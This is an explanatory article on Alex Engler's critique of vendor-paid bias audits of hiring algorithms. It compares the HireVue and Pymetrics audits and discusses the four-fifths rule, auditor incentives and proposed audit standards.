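# Alex Engler on auditing hiring algorithms and the limits of AI audits

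## Hiring algorithms, bias tests and Engler's writing on them

Alex Engler, a data scientist and then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, argued in 2021 that an audit does little to hold a hiring software company accountable if the company pays for it and there is no other oversight. He wanted audits to continue, but with an agreed standard for what they must include and a government agency able to check the results.

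Hiring algorithms score or rank job applicants. Some large employers write their own, but most of the argument concerns vendors, which build hiring software and sell it to employers. In his main paper on the subject, the Brookings Institution's *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler cited an industry survey in which 55% of human resources leaders in the United States reported using predictive algorithms in hiring. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, put the number of commercial AI tools for human resources at more than 250.

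### How a hiring tool scores applicants

Hiring has four rough stages. An employer gathers a pool of candidates (sourcing), cuts the pool down (screening), interviews the people who remain, and chooses who gets an offer. Vendors sell software for nearly all of this. LinkedIn, Monster and Indeed match profiles to vacancies. Other products read résumés, or give applicants a questionnaire or a computer game and use the results to predict how well they would do the job. In an automated interview, the applicant answers set questions alone in front of a camera. Software then transcribes the answers and analyzes the text, and some products have also analyzed tone of voice or facial movement. Automated interviews are mostly used for screening, since they help decide which applicants a human interviewer will meet.

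Vendors usually build such a tool from data on people who already have the job. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, reviewed the public websites of 18 vendors of screening assessments and found that eight built assessments from data on a client's past and current employees. Suppose the client wants salespeople. It picks an outcome to predict, such as sales figures, annual review scores or how long people stay, and its existing sales staff take the assessment. The vendor then fits a statistical model that predicts each employee's outcome from measurements taken during the assessment, such as how they played a game or what words they used. Engineers call this supervised machine learning because the model is built from examples where the answer is already known. Applicants take the same assessment, the model turns their measurements into a predicted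 score, and the employer advances the high scorers.

The weakness of this procedure is that the employer has no performance data on anyone it turned down. The model can only learn what separates good from bad employees among those who were hired, so, as Raghavan and colleagues point out, it leans toward applicants who resemble them. Some vendors avoid relying on one client's records by selling a ready-made assessment that scores general traits such as "grit" or leadership. They can then draw on a larger and more varied group of people, but the assessment may suit a particular job less well. Neither choice is obviously right, and the researchers note that nobody has an objective measure of a "good" employee to train on.

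Employers may buy these products for reasons other than fairness. At the Brookings Institution's April 2021 webinar *Keeping Your Workplace Safe from Artificial Intelligence and Surveillance*, Engler said that the tools are fast and cheap, and that an employer filling a large number of positions may care about that most.

### Two ways bias gets in

The outcome an employer chooses to predict can already be biased. If managers in a sales department have for years given men better reviews than women for the same work, the review scores partly measure favoritism, and a model that predicts the scores well will predict the favoritism too. Seemingly objective figures can have the same problem. Engler's example is a salesperson's total sales, which may depend more on the quality of the leads the company provided than on skill at selling. If the best leads went to the manager's favorites, the sales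 figures partly reflect that favoritism. Making the model more accurate would not remove the bias, because the outcome it predicts would still be biased.

Bias can also enter when software converts an interview into data. Suppose two applicants give the same good answer in an automated interview, but the speech recognition software handles the second applicant's accent badly and produces a garbled transcript. The scoring model receives only the transcript, so it marks that applicant lower, even if the employer trained it on perfectly fair performance data. Engler cited research showing that speech recognition models have clear biases against African Americans and possible problems with regional and dialectal speech. He also worried about people with disabilities, whose speech or facial movement may be unlike anything in the training data.

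Leaving race and sex out of the data does not fix either problem, because other variables can stand in for them. Kimberly Houser, a business law scholar, appeared with Engler at the Brookings webinar and was more hopeful than he was about the technology. She said that vendors first removed protected characteristics, then discovered that their algorithms were using proxies for them.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

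Outsiders usually cannot see this happening, but they can sometimes see who gets through. Under American discrimination law, those results can be evidence of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. A minimum height for warehouse staff would be a simple example if the job did not require height, since it would exclude more women than men.

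To look for disparate impact, one begins with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who pass a given stage of hiring. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that did best. Say 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is

0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

The four-fifths rule treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact. The ratio for these women is exactly 0.8, so the tool passes. If one fewer woman had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78 and the tool would have failed.

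The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the federal government issued in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, has applied the guidelines to hiring tests ever since. The rule is a fairly crude rule of thumb. If five of 10 men and three of 10 women advance, the ratio is 0.6, but one more woman advancing would raise it to 0.8. Lawyers and statisticians still disagree about whether and how to combine the rule with tests of statistical significance.

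Failing the rule also doesn't mean that an employer has broken the law. Raghavan and colleagues describe three steps in a disparate impact case. The person suing must first show that the selection procedure produces a disparate impact. The employer may then defend the procedure as a business necessity, normally by showing that it is valid, meaning that its scores are related to job performance. If that defense holds up, the person suing can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer about as well with less disparity. The law therefore forbids only disparate impact that is unjustified or avoidable, and a tool with a ratio of 0.7 may be legal. A tool with a ratio of 1 would still be illegal if it openly held men and women to different standards, which the law bans separately as disparate treatment. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the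 Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the underlying question about any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

The impact ratio doesn't show whether a hiring tool works, but vendors have a reason to treat it as if it did. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer has to validate a selection procedure only if it has a disparate impact. A vendor that adjusts its model until the ratio clears 0.8 therefore spares its clients the legal duty to show that the tool works. Among the vendors Raghavan and colleagues studied, all those that made concrete claims about removing bias defined this as equal outcomes and compliance with the four-fifths rule. Information about whether the assessments predicted anything was much harder to find.

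Engler warned that small biases in individual algorithms could add up over the whole hiring process. If an employer uses three automated stages in a row, each with an impact ratio of 0.9 for women, every stage passes the four-fifths rule. But a woman's chance of passing all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, of a man's, so the process as a whole fails. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that regulations still don't make clear whether to measure compliance at screening, at interview or at the final offer.

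The four-fifths rule's official standing is now in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives the US executive branch its legal opinions, told the EEOC in June that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. By October the EEOC had submitted a proposal to rescind the guidelines for White House review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Employers could still be liable for disparate impact without the guidelines, as lawyers explained in the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026). Engler was writing five years earlier, when the rule was the standard benchmark.

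### What an algorithmic audit is

In an algorithmic audit, someone other than the developer examines an algorithmic system and checks claims about it, such as the claim that it is free of bias. Engler defended the word "audit" in a footnote to his Brookings paper. He allowed that judging whether a system is good or bad for society is perhaps an assessment, but said that auditors do compare a company's internal evidence with its public statements.

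Beyond that, the term "audit" had little fixed meaning in 2021. A company could use it for an examination of code and data, or for interviews and workshops with its employees about what might go wrong. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021), Rumman Chowdhury, who had founded an auditing company called Parity and was by then at Twitter, estimated that only 10 to 20 reputable firms audited algorithms.

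Engler listed the decisions that this looseness leaves open, including which models to examine. By "model" he meant the result of running an algorithm on a particular dataset, so one vendor might produce a separate model for each job at each client, hundreds or even thousands in a year. An auditor could examine one model, many of one type, or a random sample of all of them. If an auditor examines only one model and finds no problems, a job applicant learns very little about the model that will score her.

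The audit also depends on whose numbers the auditor uses. An auditor with the applicant records can calculate selection rates independently and notice, for instance, that someone dropped a group of awkward cases before the analysis, while one who accepts the vendor's own statistics has to trust that nobody did. Access to the code and the trained model similarly lets the auditor run invented applicants through the model and check the results. Finally, someone has to decide whether to publish all of the findings, publish part of them, or share them only with the company that paid for the audit.

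Engler wrote that, depending on these decisions, an audit could amount to private introspection, real public accountability or "theater for public relations." He did not think technical skill would settle the decisions. In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable*, an article for the business magazine Fast Company, Engler (2021) wrote that there are "countless subjective choices in each specific audit," and that they can easily tip the result in the client's favor.

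### Engler's three texts and where he starts from

Before joining Brookings, Engler spent ten years as a data scientist in policy organizations. These included the Urban Institute, the Congressional Research Service and the social policy research group MDRC, according to his biography at Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation. He also taught at the University of Chicago and Georgetown. He has since left Brookings.

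Engler makes his case in three main texts. The Fast Company article appeared in January 2021, shortly after HireVue (2021), a vendor of video interviews, announced that an outside audit had found its assessments to "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." Engler had read the audit and thought the company was misrepresenting it. The Brookings paper, published on 12 March 2021, gives the fullest statement of his view. It compares HireVue's audit with a second one and lists what a proper audit should contain. In January 2023 he gave evidence at an EEOC hearing on automated hiring. His written statement, the *Testimony of Alex C. Engler*, is shorter and mostly concerns what the agency should do.

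Engler did not oppose hiring algorithms, and in the Brookings paper he discussed at length how badly people do the same job. He cited a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under white-sounding and African American-sounding names, and a 2017 meta-analysis of 28 studies that found no change in hiring discrimination against African Americans over 25 years and only a modest decline for Latinos. Training people out of implicit bias has proved very difficult. Cognitive ability tests, which employers used for decades before anyone applied machine learning to hiring, can also have large racial disparities. Engler concluded that the older ways of hiring "should not necessarily be considered preferable."

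Engler also accepted the main argument for hiring algorithms, that people can inspect and correct them in ways they cannot with a manager's intuition. A vendor can change the outcome a model predicts or how an employer uses the rankings. At the April webinar, an audience member asked why it should matter whether a human or a machine discriminates. "I'm not arguing against the algorithmic process," Engler replied, and he called the shift to software an opportunity to enforce discrimination law in a way nobody had managed before.

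He doubted that the improvement would happen on its own. Careful work on fairness takes time from expensive data scientists who could be building a new feature or a model for the next client, and employers comparing vendors find that they all advertise unbiased models. "By default is it better or worse? I don't know," he said at the same event, and he acknowledged in the paper that vendors' secrecy had so far prevented any systematic study of the tools in use. Five years later, Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed the research and still found it unclear whether AI hiring systems reduce bias.

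Engler therefore thought employers may use these tools if someone independent can verify that they are fair, and if breaking the law has consequences. He came closest to calling for a prohibition when discussing commercial facial analysis, which he regarded as largely pseudoscience. He thought a total ban on using it to judge applicants' emotions was worth considering.

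## Two audits compared: HireVue and Pymetrics

In his Brookings paper, Engler compared two recent audits of hiring software and thought Pymetrics's was much better than HireVue's. HireVue had hired a consultancy, O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), which mostly read documents and interviewed people. Pymetrics, which sells game-based assessments, had paid researchers at Northeastern University, who read its source code and tried to trick the software into producing a biased model.

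### What ORCAA examined

ORCAA's founder is Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book critical of algorithms. Her firm carried out the audit in April and May 2020. The main source on the audit is ORCAA's eight-page report, *Description of Algorithmic Audit*, dated 15 December 2020.

The audit covered only the ready-made assessments that employers give to students and other early-career applicants. An applicant answers interview questions on a webcam and plays psychometric games, which are short computer games meant to measure mental traits. HireVue's algorithms use both to score the applicant on eight competencies: communication, team orientation, problem solving, willingness to learn, adaptability, dependability, drive for results, and cognitive ability. The employer then ranks the applicants by score, invites the highest-ranked to an in-person interview,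 rejects the lowest-ranked, and passes the rest to a human reviewer.

ORCAA's audit, which it described as "an extended conversation," had four steps. The auditors first settled on the use case and read HireVue's background documents. Next, they asked people with a stake in the tool how it could fail and how that would affect them. They interviewed HireVue's data scientists, psychologists, lawyers and product staff, as well as a client, an outside AI fairness researcher, and three organizations representing neuro-atypical and minority candidates. The auditors then put everyone's concerns on a grid, called an ethical matrix, and worked with HireVue to decide which were most serious. Finally, they helped the company list actions to address the concerns.

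The auditors did not look at HireVue's code or training data, according to The Markup. They tried out the assessment platform as if they were candidates, according to HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* (2022), and asked HireVue's own data scientists for statistics.

### What ORCAA found

ORCAA's main finding, which HireVue later publicized, was that the assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias. ORCAA also wrote that HireVue makes sure every assessment meets the main legal standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age. This finding relied on HireVue's existing testing procedure. The company calculates the impact ratio for each assessment and checks whether the difference in passing rates is statistically significant. It withholds an assessment if the disparity is both large and significant. If the evidence is mixed, it releases the assessment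 but advises clients not to reject anyone based on it. ORCAA described this procedure in some detail but published no impact ratio for any real assessment. The only ratio in the report, 0.93, is a made-up example in a footnote.

The interviews produced the more interesting findings. HireVue's software sends a video to a human reviewer for scoring if it contains too little for the algorithm to score, for instance because the applicant is inaudible or says almost nothing. This happened with about 5% of videos. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed by ethnicity, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know." After checking that its training data contained enough short answers, HireVue let the algorithm score them, and the gap closed.

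It is hard to tell whether this helped the applicants. HireVue had originally sent such videos to human reviewers because it worried that an algorithm with so little information might treat some groups unfairly. The change made the groups equally likely to get a human reviewer, but ORCAA gave no figures on how applicants with short answers scored afterwards.

Other problems were unresolved when ORCAA wrote its report. HireVue had compared the scores of native and non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents, and it was still working with a transcription vendor to find out how accents affected scores. It had also found signs that some groups were more likely to abandon an assessment partway through, and a comparison of scores would leave those applicants out.

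ORCAA did check one kind of accuracy. It reported that the models predict the scores that trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have earned on psychometric tests. This doesn't show that high scorers do better at the job. HireVue hired a different firm, Landers Workforce Science, to examine that question.

### HireVue's press release and Engler's charges

Engler's most serious charge was that HireVue misrepresented the audit in its press release of 12 January 2021. He said "a partial quote and misleading phrasing" made a narrow audit sound like approval of all the company's assessments.

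The documents mostly support him. ORCAA's report covered ready-made assessments for early-career applicants, and it said that "the assessments" work as advertised. HireVue's release changed this to "[HireVue] assessments," which sounds like everything the company sells. As HireVue pointed out to The Markup, the release did go on to mention early-career hiring, but it called this "a representative use case." ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall," and had encouraged HireVue to choose a "challenging" case because difficult examples are more instructive.

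Lindsey Zuloaga, HireVue's chief data scientist, called the assessment both "representative" and "complex and challenging" in *Industry leadership* (2021), a blog post published on the same day as the release. She later told The Markup that the case overlapped substantially with the assessments most HireVue candidates take. That may be true, since a difficult case can also be common. But ORCAA had specifically declined to vouch for it, and the release gave no indication of this. Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, denied that the company had mischaracterized anything, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

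However, ORCAA's wording made the release easier to write. "Work as advertised" is a strong conclusion to draw from documents, interviews and the vendor's own statistics. ORCAA also ended the report by praising HireVue for commissioning an audit that nobody required, citing this as evidence that the company "cares about issues of fairness and bias." Engler blamed HireVue alone and speculated that O'Neil was unhappy about how it had used her report.

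Engler was right that the audit was narrow, as ORCAA itself had said. The audit excluded custom assessments, which predict an outcome the client chooses and so are the most exposed to biased reviews and sales figures. ORCAA also did not verify the fixes HireVue said it had made.

It is less clear who made the audit narrow. Engler wrote that ORCAA's report "makes it clear that ORCAA proposed more holistic examinations" of HireVue's algorithms, but the report doesn't make this clear. It contains the warning that the audit was not comprehensive and the remark about choosing a challenging case, but no account of a broader proposal that HireVue turned down. Zuloaga, by contrast, told The Markup that HireVue was open to any type of audit, including one of its whole process, and that ORCAA asked to concentrate on a single use case to keep the discussions concrete. She also said that HireVue had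 not limited the auditors' access in any way, and later told HR Brew that her team had supplied every analysis the auditors requested.

O'Neil has not publicly confirmed or contradicted this account. If Zuloaga is right, the case is a poor example of a vendor restricting its auditor, but it still shows a vendor overselling the result. Engler's Brookings paper, published two months later, does not repeat the claim about a broader proposal.

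#### Facial analysis

HireVue announced in the same release that it had removed visual analysis from its new assessments. Engler correctly pointed out that older assessments would still use it. ORCAA reported that HireVue was removing visual features from existing models only as each came up for annual review. Engler also mocked the company for calling the change "proactive," since it followed a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission and the resignation of an adviser, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, over the company's resistance to dropping video analysis. Parker largely conceded the point when he told VentureBeat that the decision followed negative news coverage as well as an internal review.

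Engler's claim that the audit did not examine facial analysis is slightly overstated. ORCAA recorded concerns that facial analysis might make applicants uncomfortable and might flag people with head or face coverings for human review more often than others. But ORCAA did not test how the visual features affected applicants' scores.

Such a test would have been useful. A HireVue executive had said in 2019 that facial analysis could account for 10% to 30% of a competency score. Zuloaga later told Kahn (2021), in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, that nonverbal data usually added only about 0.25% to a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The 2019 figures are shares of the score, while the later ones are gains in predictive power, so if both are roughly right, an applicant's face could change her score considerably while making it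 hardly any more accurate.

#### Access to the report and O'Neil's reaction

Engler complained that he could not quote the audit in his article because he had to agree not to share it in any way before downloading it. VentureBeat's reporter also had to sign a legal agreement before reading it. HireVue told The Markup that it had been transparent because the report was publicly available, but only people who accepted the terms could read it. In April 2022, HR Brew described the report as available for download and mentioned no such condition. ORCAA did not offer an alternative copy when the audit came out. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021), a notice on ORCAA's website, sent readers to HireVue.

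O'Neil declined to comment for Engler's article and told The Markup that she could not discuss the audit. In an undated email interview, *Lawmakers should provide rule-based descriptions*, AlgorithmWatch asked her how auditors could resist their clients' wishes. She replied that "part of the problem is the client pays" and added that ORCAA had "very little leverage" over whether clients published its findings. Her comments are close to Engler's view, but they were not about HireVue. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, did address HireVue, telling VentureBeat that anyone unhappy with how the company released the results should consider the lack of legal requirements.

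Kahn, who edits AI coverage at Fortune, was less critical than Engler. He thought public relations might have been part of HireVue's motive, but he called the company a pioneer and an example for others. Engler acknowledged that the audit might have helped HireVue improve its products.

### The Pymetrics audit

Pymetrics builds a separate model for each client. Typically, 50 to 100 of the client's best employees in a given job play twelve games, and the software compares their play with that of an outside group. The model sorts applicants into "highly recommended," "recommended" and "not recommended," usually with cutoffs at the 70th and 50th percentiles. Before deploying a model, Pymetrics tests it on a large group of past players who have reported their race and sex. The company said it never deployed a model with an impact ratio below 0.8 at either cutoff.

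Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a paper they presented at a conference in March 2021, describe how the Northeastern team checked this claim the previous summer. They asked five questions:

1. Does the code calculate impact ratios correctly?
2. Do the models use race or sex as an input?
3. Could a client supply bad data and get a biased model past the tests?
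4. Does Pymetrics have safeguards against mistakes or misconduct by its own staff?
5. Does the way it prepares the data distort the bias tests?

Pymetrics gave the team eight notebooks, which are files containing a data scientist's code and its results. One was a blank template and seven came from finished work for clients. Only one of the seven came with the data it used, and the auditors spent most of their time on that notebook.

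The team took several precautions to stay independent. It did not tell Pymetrics which tests it planned to run, and when it needed technical help or extra data, it did not explain why. Pymetrics paid through a grant to the university, and paid in full before the auditors delivered their findings. The contract let the auditors publish anything except source code, data and internal manuals, even if the results made the company look bad, but they agreed to give Pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem before discussing it publicly, a practice borrowed from computer security. Christo Wilson, who led the team, posted the contract and the budget on a web page called *Algorithm Audits*.

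Pymetrics passed its audit. Its code calculated impact ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial and ethnic groups, and its models did not use demographic data as an input. The auditors also posed as a dishonest client and invented training data, for example by overloading it with white men. Each time, the software either found a model that satisfied the four-fifths rule or found none and could not continue.

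The technical safeguards against staff misconduct were weaker. Pymetrics' software did not stop a data scientist from skipping the bias tests and uploading a model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions, which a second data scientist had to review, and the auditors thought this was reasonable.

The fifth question produced the most complicated result. Players sometimes skip part of a game, and Pymetrics fills each gap with the median, the middle value for all players. In their original report to the company, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues found that Black players tended to have more gaps than others. The groups also often played differently, so the median could misrepresent some of them. To test this, the auditors deleted some of the values from 8,120 complete records and tried seven methods of filling them in.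 The median was the least accurate. But when they filled the gaps in the test data with the better methods and recalculated the impact ratios, the client's model still passed the four-fifths rule at every cutoff up to the 80th percentile, which is stricter than the cutoffs Pymetrics normally uses.

ORCAA's interviews had revealed a similar problem with short answers at HireVue, but HireVue analyzed the data itself, and ORCAA took its word that the fix had worked. The Northeastern auditors had the data and could check for themselves whether the problem changed the outcome.

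### How much better the Pymetrics audit was

Engler judged the Pymetrics audit "substantially better" in depth and transparency, and on the evidence this is fair, but the audit still depended on the company. Pymetrics, rather than the auditors, drew the random sample of five client notebooks. A sixth came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias tests. The auditors assumed that the company was acting in good faith and that it actually used the code and data it gave them. Watching a Pymetrics data scientist build and deploy a model gave them some reassurance, but the company ran that demonstration too.

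The auditors examined the code of seven models, as Engler wrote, but they had the data for only one, so the sample also supports less than his summary suggests. He also wrote that they disclosed no specific bias statistics for finished models, but they charted that one model's impact ratios at a range of cutoffs. They reported nothing comparable for the other six.

Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question Pymetrics' choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex. A model could therefore pass while treating Black women badly, as long as Black applicants as a whole and women as a whole did well enough. Wilson and colleagues explain that Pymetrics was interested in testing such combinations but saw a risk of being sued if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognize.

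The auditors also did not investigate whether the games predict job performance. Wilson told HR Brew that he did not feel qualified to do so because "I'm not a cognitive scientist." This is a large omission, since a lottery with enough applicants would also satisfy the four-fifths rule. Frida Polli, Pymetrics's chief executive, said in 2022 that a study of the question was under review for publication.

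Four of the conference paper's eight authors, including Polli, were Pymetrics employees. According to a note in the paper, the company's staff contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results. Readers can partly check this, because the Northeastern team wrote the original report alone and published it, except for a section on model training that it redacted at Pymetrics' request. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022), a critique of the conference where the paper appeared, lists Pymetrics among its keywords and argues that disclosing who funded research is not enough to manage conflicts of interest.

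Engler suggested in the Brookings paper that if the field had clear standards, HireVue's audit might not count as an audit and would instead be called a case study or a review. Ryan Carrier, director of ForHumanity, a nonprofit that was developing certification for AI auditors, was harsher about both audits. He told HR Brew that without independent standards, certified practitioners and a ban on feedback to the client, HireVue and Pymetrics had bought "a consulting gig."

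## Why Engler says a paid audit is not enough, and what he would require of one

Engler blamed the weakness of HireVue's audit mostly on incentives. His argument, which he made most fully in his Brookings Institution paper, runs roughly like this:

1. The audited company pays the auditor and controls what the auditor gets to see.
2. An audit involves many judgment calls, and an auditor can make them in the client's favor without writing anything false.
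3. Financial auditors also work for the companies they audit, but market penalties, professional standards and the government keep them in check.
4. Auditors of hiring algorithms faced none of these checks in 2021.
5. Audits will therefore not make hiring software companies accountable on their own.

### Money, access and judgment calls

Engler wrote that an auditor may care about her reputation or professional standards, but "the need to sell their services will be the most important factor." His point is about which auditing firms survive. If vendors can choose between strict and lenient firms, the lenient ones will get more of the work, even if no individual auditor decides to go easy on a client.

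The auditor also has little power to insist on access, scope or publication. In his Fast Company article, Engler pointed out that HireVue could refuse to provide data or to widen the audit. HireVue says it refused nothing, but no rule would have prevented it from refusing.

An auditor's judgment calls can greatly change the result. Pymetrics's own researchers once pooled the results from all its clients and found no racial disparity large enough to fail the four-fifths rule. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, got the same answer when they pooled about 4.2 million applications that the company scored between 2018 and 2022. The software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. But federal guidelines call for a separate analysis of each job. When the researchers did that, 10.6% of positions had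 an impact ratio for Black applicants below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. Both calculations are correct, and an auditor free to choose could have published only the pooled result. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, mention a deliberate version of this, "discrimination-hacking," in which an auditor picks the data or models with the best-looking numbers.

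### What keeps financial auditors in check

Engler's example of a market penalty is the damage to Ernst & Young's reputation after it audited the German payments company Wirecard and missed an alleged $2 billion fraud. He thought this damage was a good thing because other auditors would notice. Shareholders lose money when an auditor misses a fraud, so they have a reason to want careful auditors.

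A biased hiring algorithm rarely produces an event as public as a bankruptcy. The vendor won't go bankrupt because its product discriminates, and a rejected applicant sees only her own rejection. To find out whether the software treated women worse than men, she would need the results of many other applicants. Engler thought a company might even be better off not checking for bias. Amazon discovered that its résumé tool was biased against women and eventually scrapped it, but after a Reuters reporter uncovered the story, people remembered the sexist algorithm, not that Amazon had caught the problem itself.

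Employers could reward vendors that buy rigorous audits, but they may not look closely enough to tell which audits are rigorous. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied the Pymetrics data, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that buyers who read about an audit "tend to take that finding at face value."

The second check is professional standards. Financial auditors in the United States follow the Generally Accepted Auditing Standards, which limit the choices they can make. Engler mistakenly attributes these to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rules companies follow when preparing their financial statements. The Auditing Standards Board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the auditing standards, as Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight*. The error doesn't hurt his argument, which only requires that auditors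 have a common standard. AI auditors still lack one. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing integrated AI systems, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different qualities.

The government's role is partly a matter of liability. Investors can sue an accountant who negligently misses a fraud, and an accountant who ignored the professional standards will find it harder to claim she was diligent. But if an auditor clears a hiring algorithm and an applicant later wins a discrimination suit over it, the auditor owes nothing unless her contract says otherwise. Applicants are also unlikely to sue, since they can rarely get the data to prove their case.

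Governments can also check the work directly. Engler thought taxes showed this most clearly. If the Internal Revenue Service keeps fining one accountant's clients, other people will hire someone else. For corporate audits, the closest equivalent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal. Engler conceded that the PCAOB had made little use of its powers and that its effect on the market was uncertain.

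### How well the argument holds up

Engler generalized from two audits, each paid for by the vendor being audited. He observed that academics with other income did the thorough one, while a firm that depended on such work did the narrow one. This fits his theory, but the two teams also differed in skills, methods and contracts, and HireVue says ORCAA chose the narrow scope itself. Two cases aren't enough to tell how much of the difference was due to money.

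There is much better evidence from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required heavily polluting plants to hire and pay an auditor every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment there with the state regulator and 473 plants. Half the plants kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, and a central fund paid them a flat fee. An independent agency also repeated some of the measurements on unannounced visits, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

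Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. The plants also began to pollute less.

The experiment strongly supports Engler's general point that an auditor's incentives affect what she reports. It doesn't isolate the effect of payment, because the researchers changed four things at once. Raji and colleagues overstate the result by describing the experiment as if it had tested payment alone. Repeating a measurement of soot from a chimney is also easier than checking whether an auditor chose a sensible definition of bias.

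The old system in Gujarat already had certified auditors, a limit on how many years in a row they could audit the same plant, and severe penalties for cheating. Yet plants often paid less for an audit than it would have cost to take the measurements. The regulator barely reviewed the reports, so the rules had little effect. So Engler was probably right that a good standard for algorithmic audits would need somebody to enforce it.

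Concern for their reputation may help auditors resist pressure from clients more than Engler allowed. Sloane, Moss and Chowdhury (2022), in *A Silicon Valley love triangle*, argue that outside auditors have to do good work to keep their reputation, even when the audited company pays them. Chowdhury told The Markup that she had turned down audits because the companies wanted to review the results before publication. But those companies could then look for a less scrupulous auditor.

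Engler may also have conceded too much about the PCAOB. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found the board's inspections improved audits by driving weaker auditors out of the market. Another study found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it could not, who mostly audited foreign companies. But in the Wirecard case, Ernst & Young missed the alleged fraud even though it had professional standards to follow and a reputation to lose.

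#### Whether tougher audits would scare companies away

Engler's paper doesn't resolve a problem that O'Neil described to The Markup. She said companies' lawyers often advise against hiring her, because if she found a problem the company couldn't fix, it would lose "plausible deniability." She said this was the most common reason she didn't get a job.

A tougher audit is more likely to find such a problem, so as long as audits are voluntary, a tougher standard will probably mean fewer of them, mainly of vendors that expect to pass. Some companies would still volunteer, as Pymetrics did. Engler hoped that defining a proper audit would encourage more rigorous ones even before the government stepped in, but O'Neil's experience suggests it could also encourage vendors to avoid audits. This strengthens Engler's case for government oversight, since a vendor can't escape a compulsory audit by declining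 to hire an auditor.

### The alternative of letting outsiders in

Engler's proposals mostly concern auditors under contract to the vendor. Raji and colleagues are more interested in people the company did not hire, such as journalists, academics and campaigners, who have made some of the most important discoveries of algorithmic bias. Companies can make this work difficult or legally risky. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying how it delivers ads, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed watchdog groups.

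Raji and colleagues consider lack of access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. They suggest that an oversight board could vet outside auditors and arrange for them to test a company's system, perhaps through an interface that keeps the code hidden. Professional standards could limit auditors' legal liability. The researchers also propose a register of audit results and a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help auditors decide where to look.

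They agree with Engler about the need for standards and oversight, but they also argue that, ideally, the company would neither choose the auditor nor pay her directly. A regulator or an accreditation body could choose her, or a central fund could pay her. They criticize even the Pymetrics audit because the company helped frame the questions. Engler's criteria cover the auditor's contract in detail but not who selects her, which looks like a serious omission after the Gujarat experiment.

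The study by Bommasani and colleagues shows what outsiders can find if they have access. Their agreement with Pymetrics gave the company no power to edit, restrict or veto the research. But they got the data because Pymetrics was willing to share it, and a vendor with more to hide could have refused.

### What Engler would require of an audit

Engler presented his criteria as a starting point that a professional standards organization could develop with experts and companies. He did not expect every criterion to apply to every product.

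#### Independence and payment

The auditor should receive her fee before she delivers the results, and she should have no other financial relationship with the vendor. This would stop the vendor from withholding payment over a bad report or rewarding a good one with consulting work. She should also be free to publish, apart from narrow exceptions for proprietary information that both sides agree on in advance, so the vendor can't suppress her findings. If she keeps her methods to herself, the vendor can't prepare for the tests.

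Even an auditor who is paid early has a reason to be lenient if they hope to get the contract again next year. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on audits of the leading AI companies, recommends moving toward payment models in which auditors don't depend directly on the audited company for money.

#### A representative sample of models

HireVue's Kevin Parker said auditing hundreds of models was unrealistic and preferred to have auditors examine the process for building them, according to TechTarget's *Why algorithmic auditing can't fully cope with AI bias in hiring*. ORCAA's Jacob Appel defended a narrow audit, saying it can go deeper. He said that if one audit is too narrow, the answer may be to do more audits.

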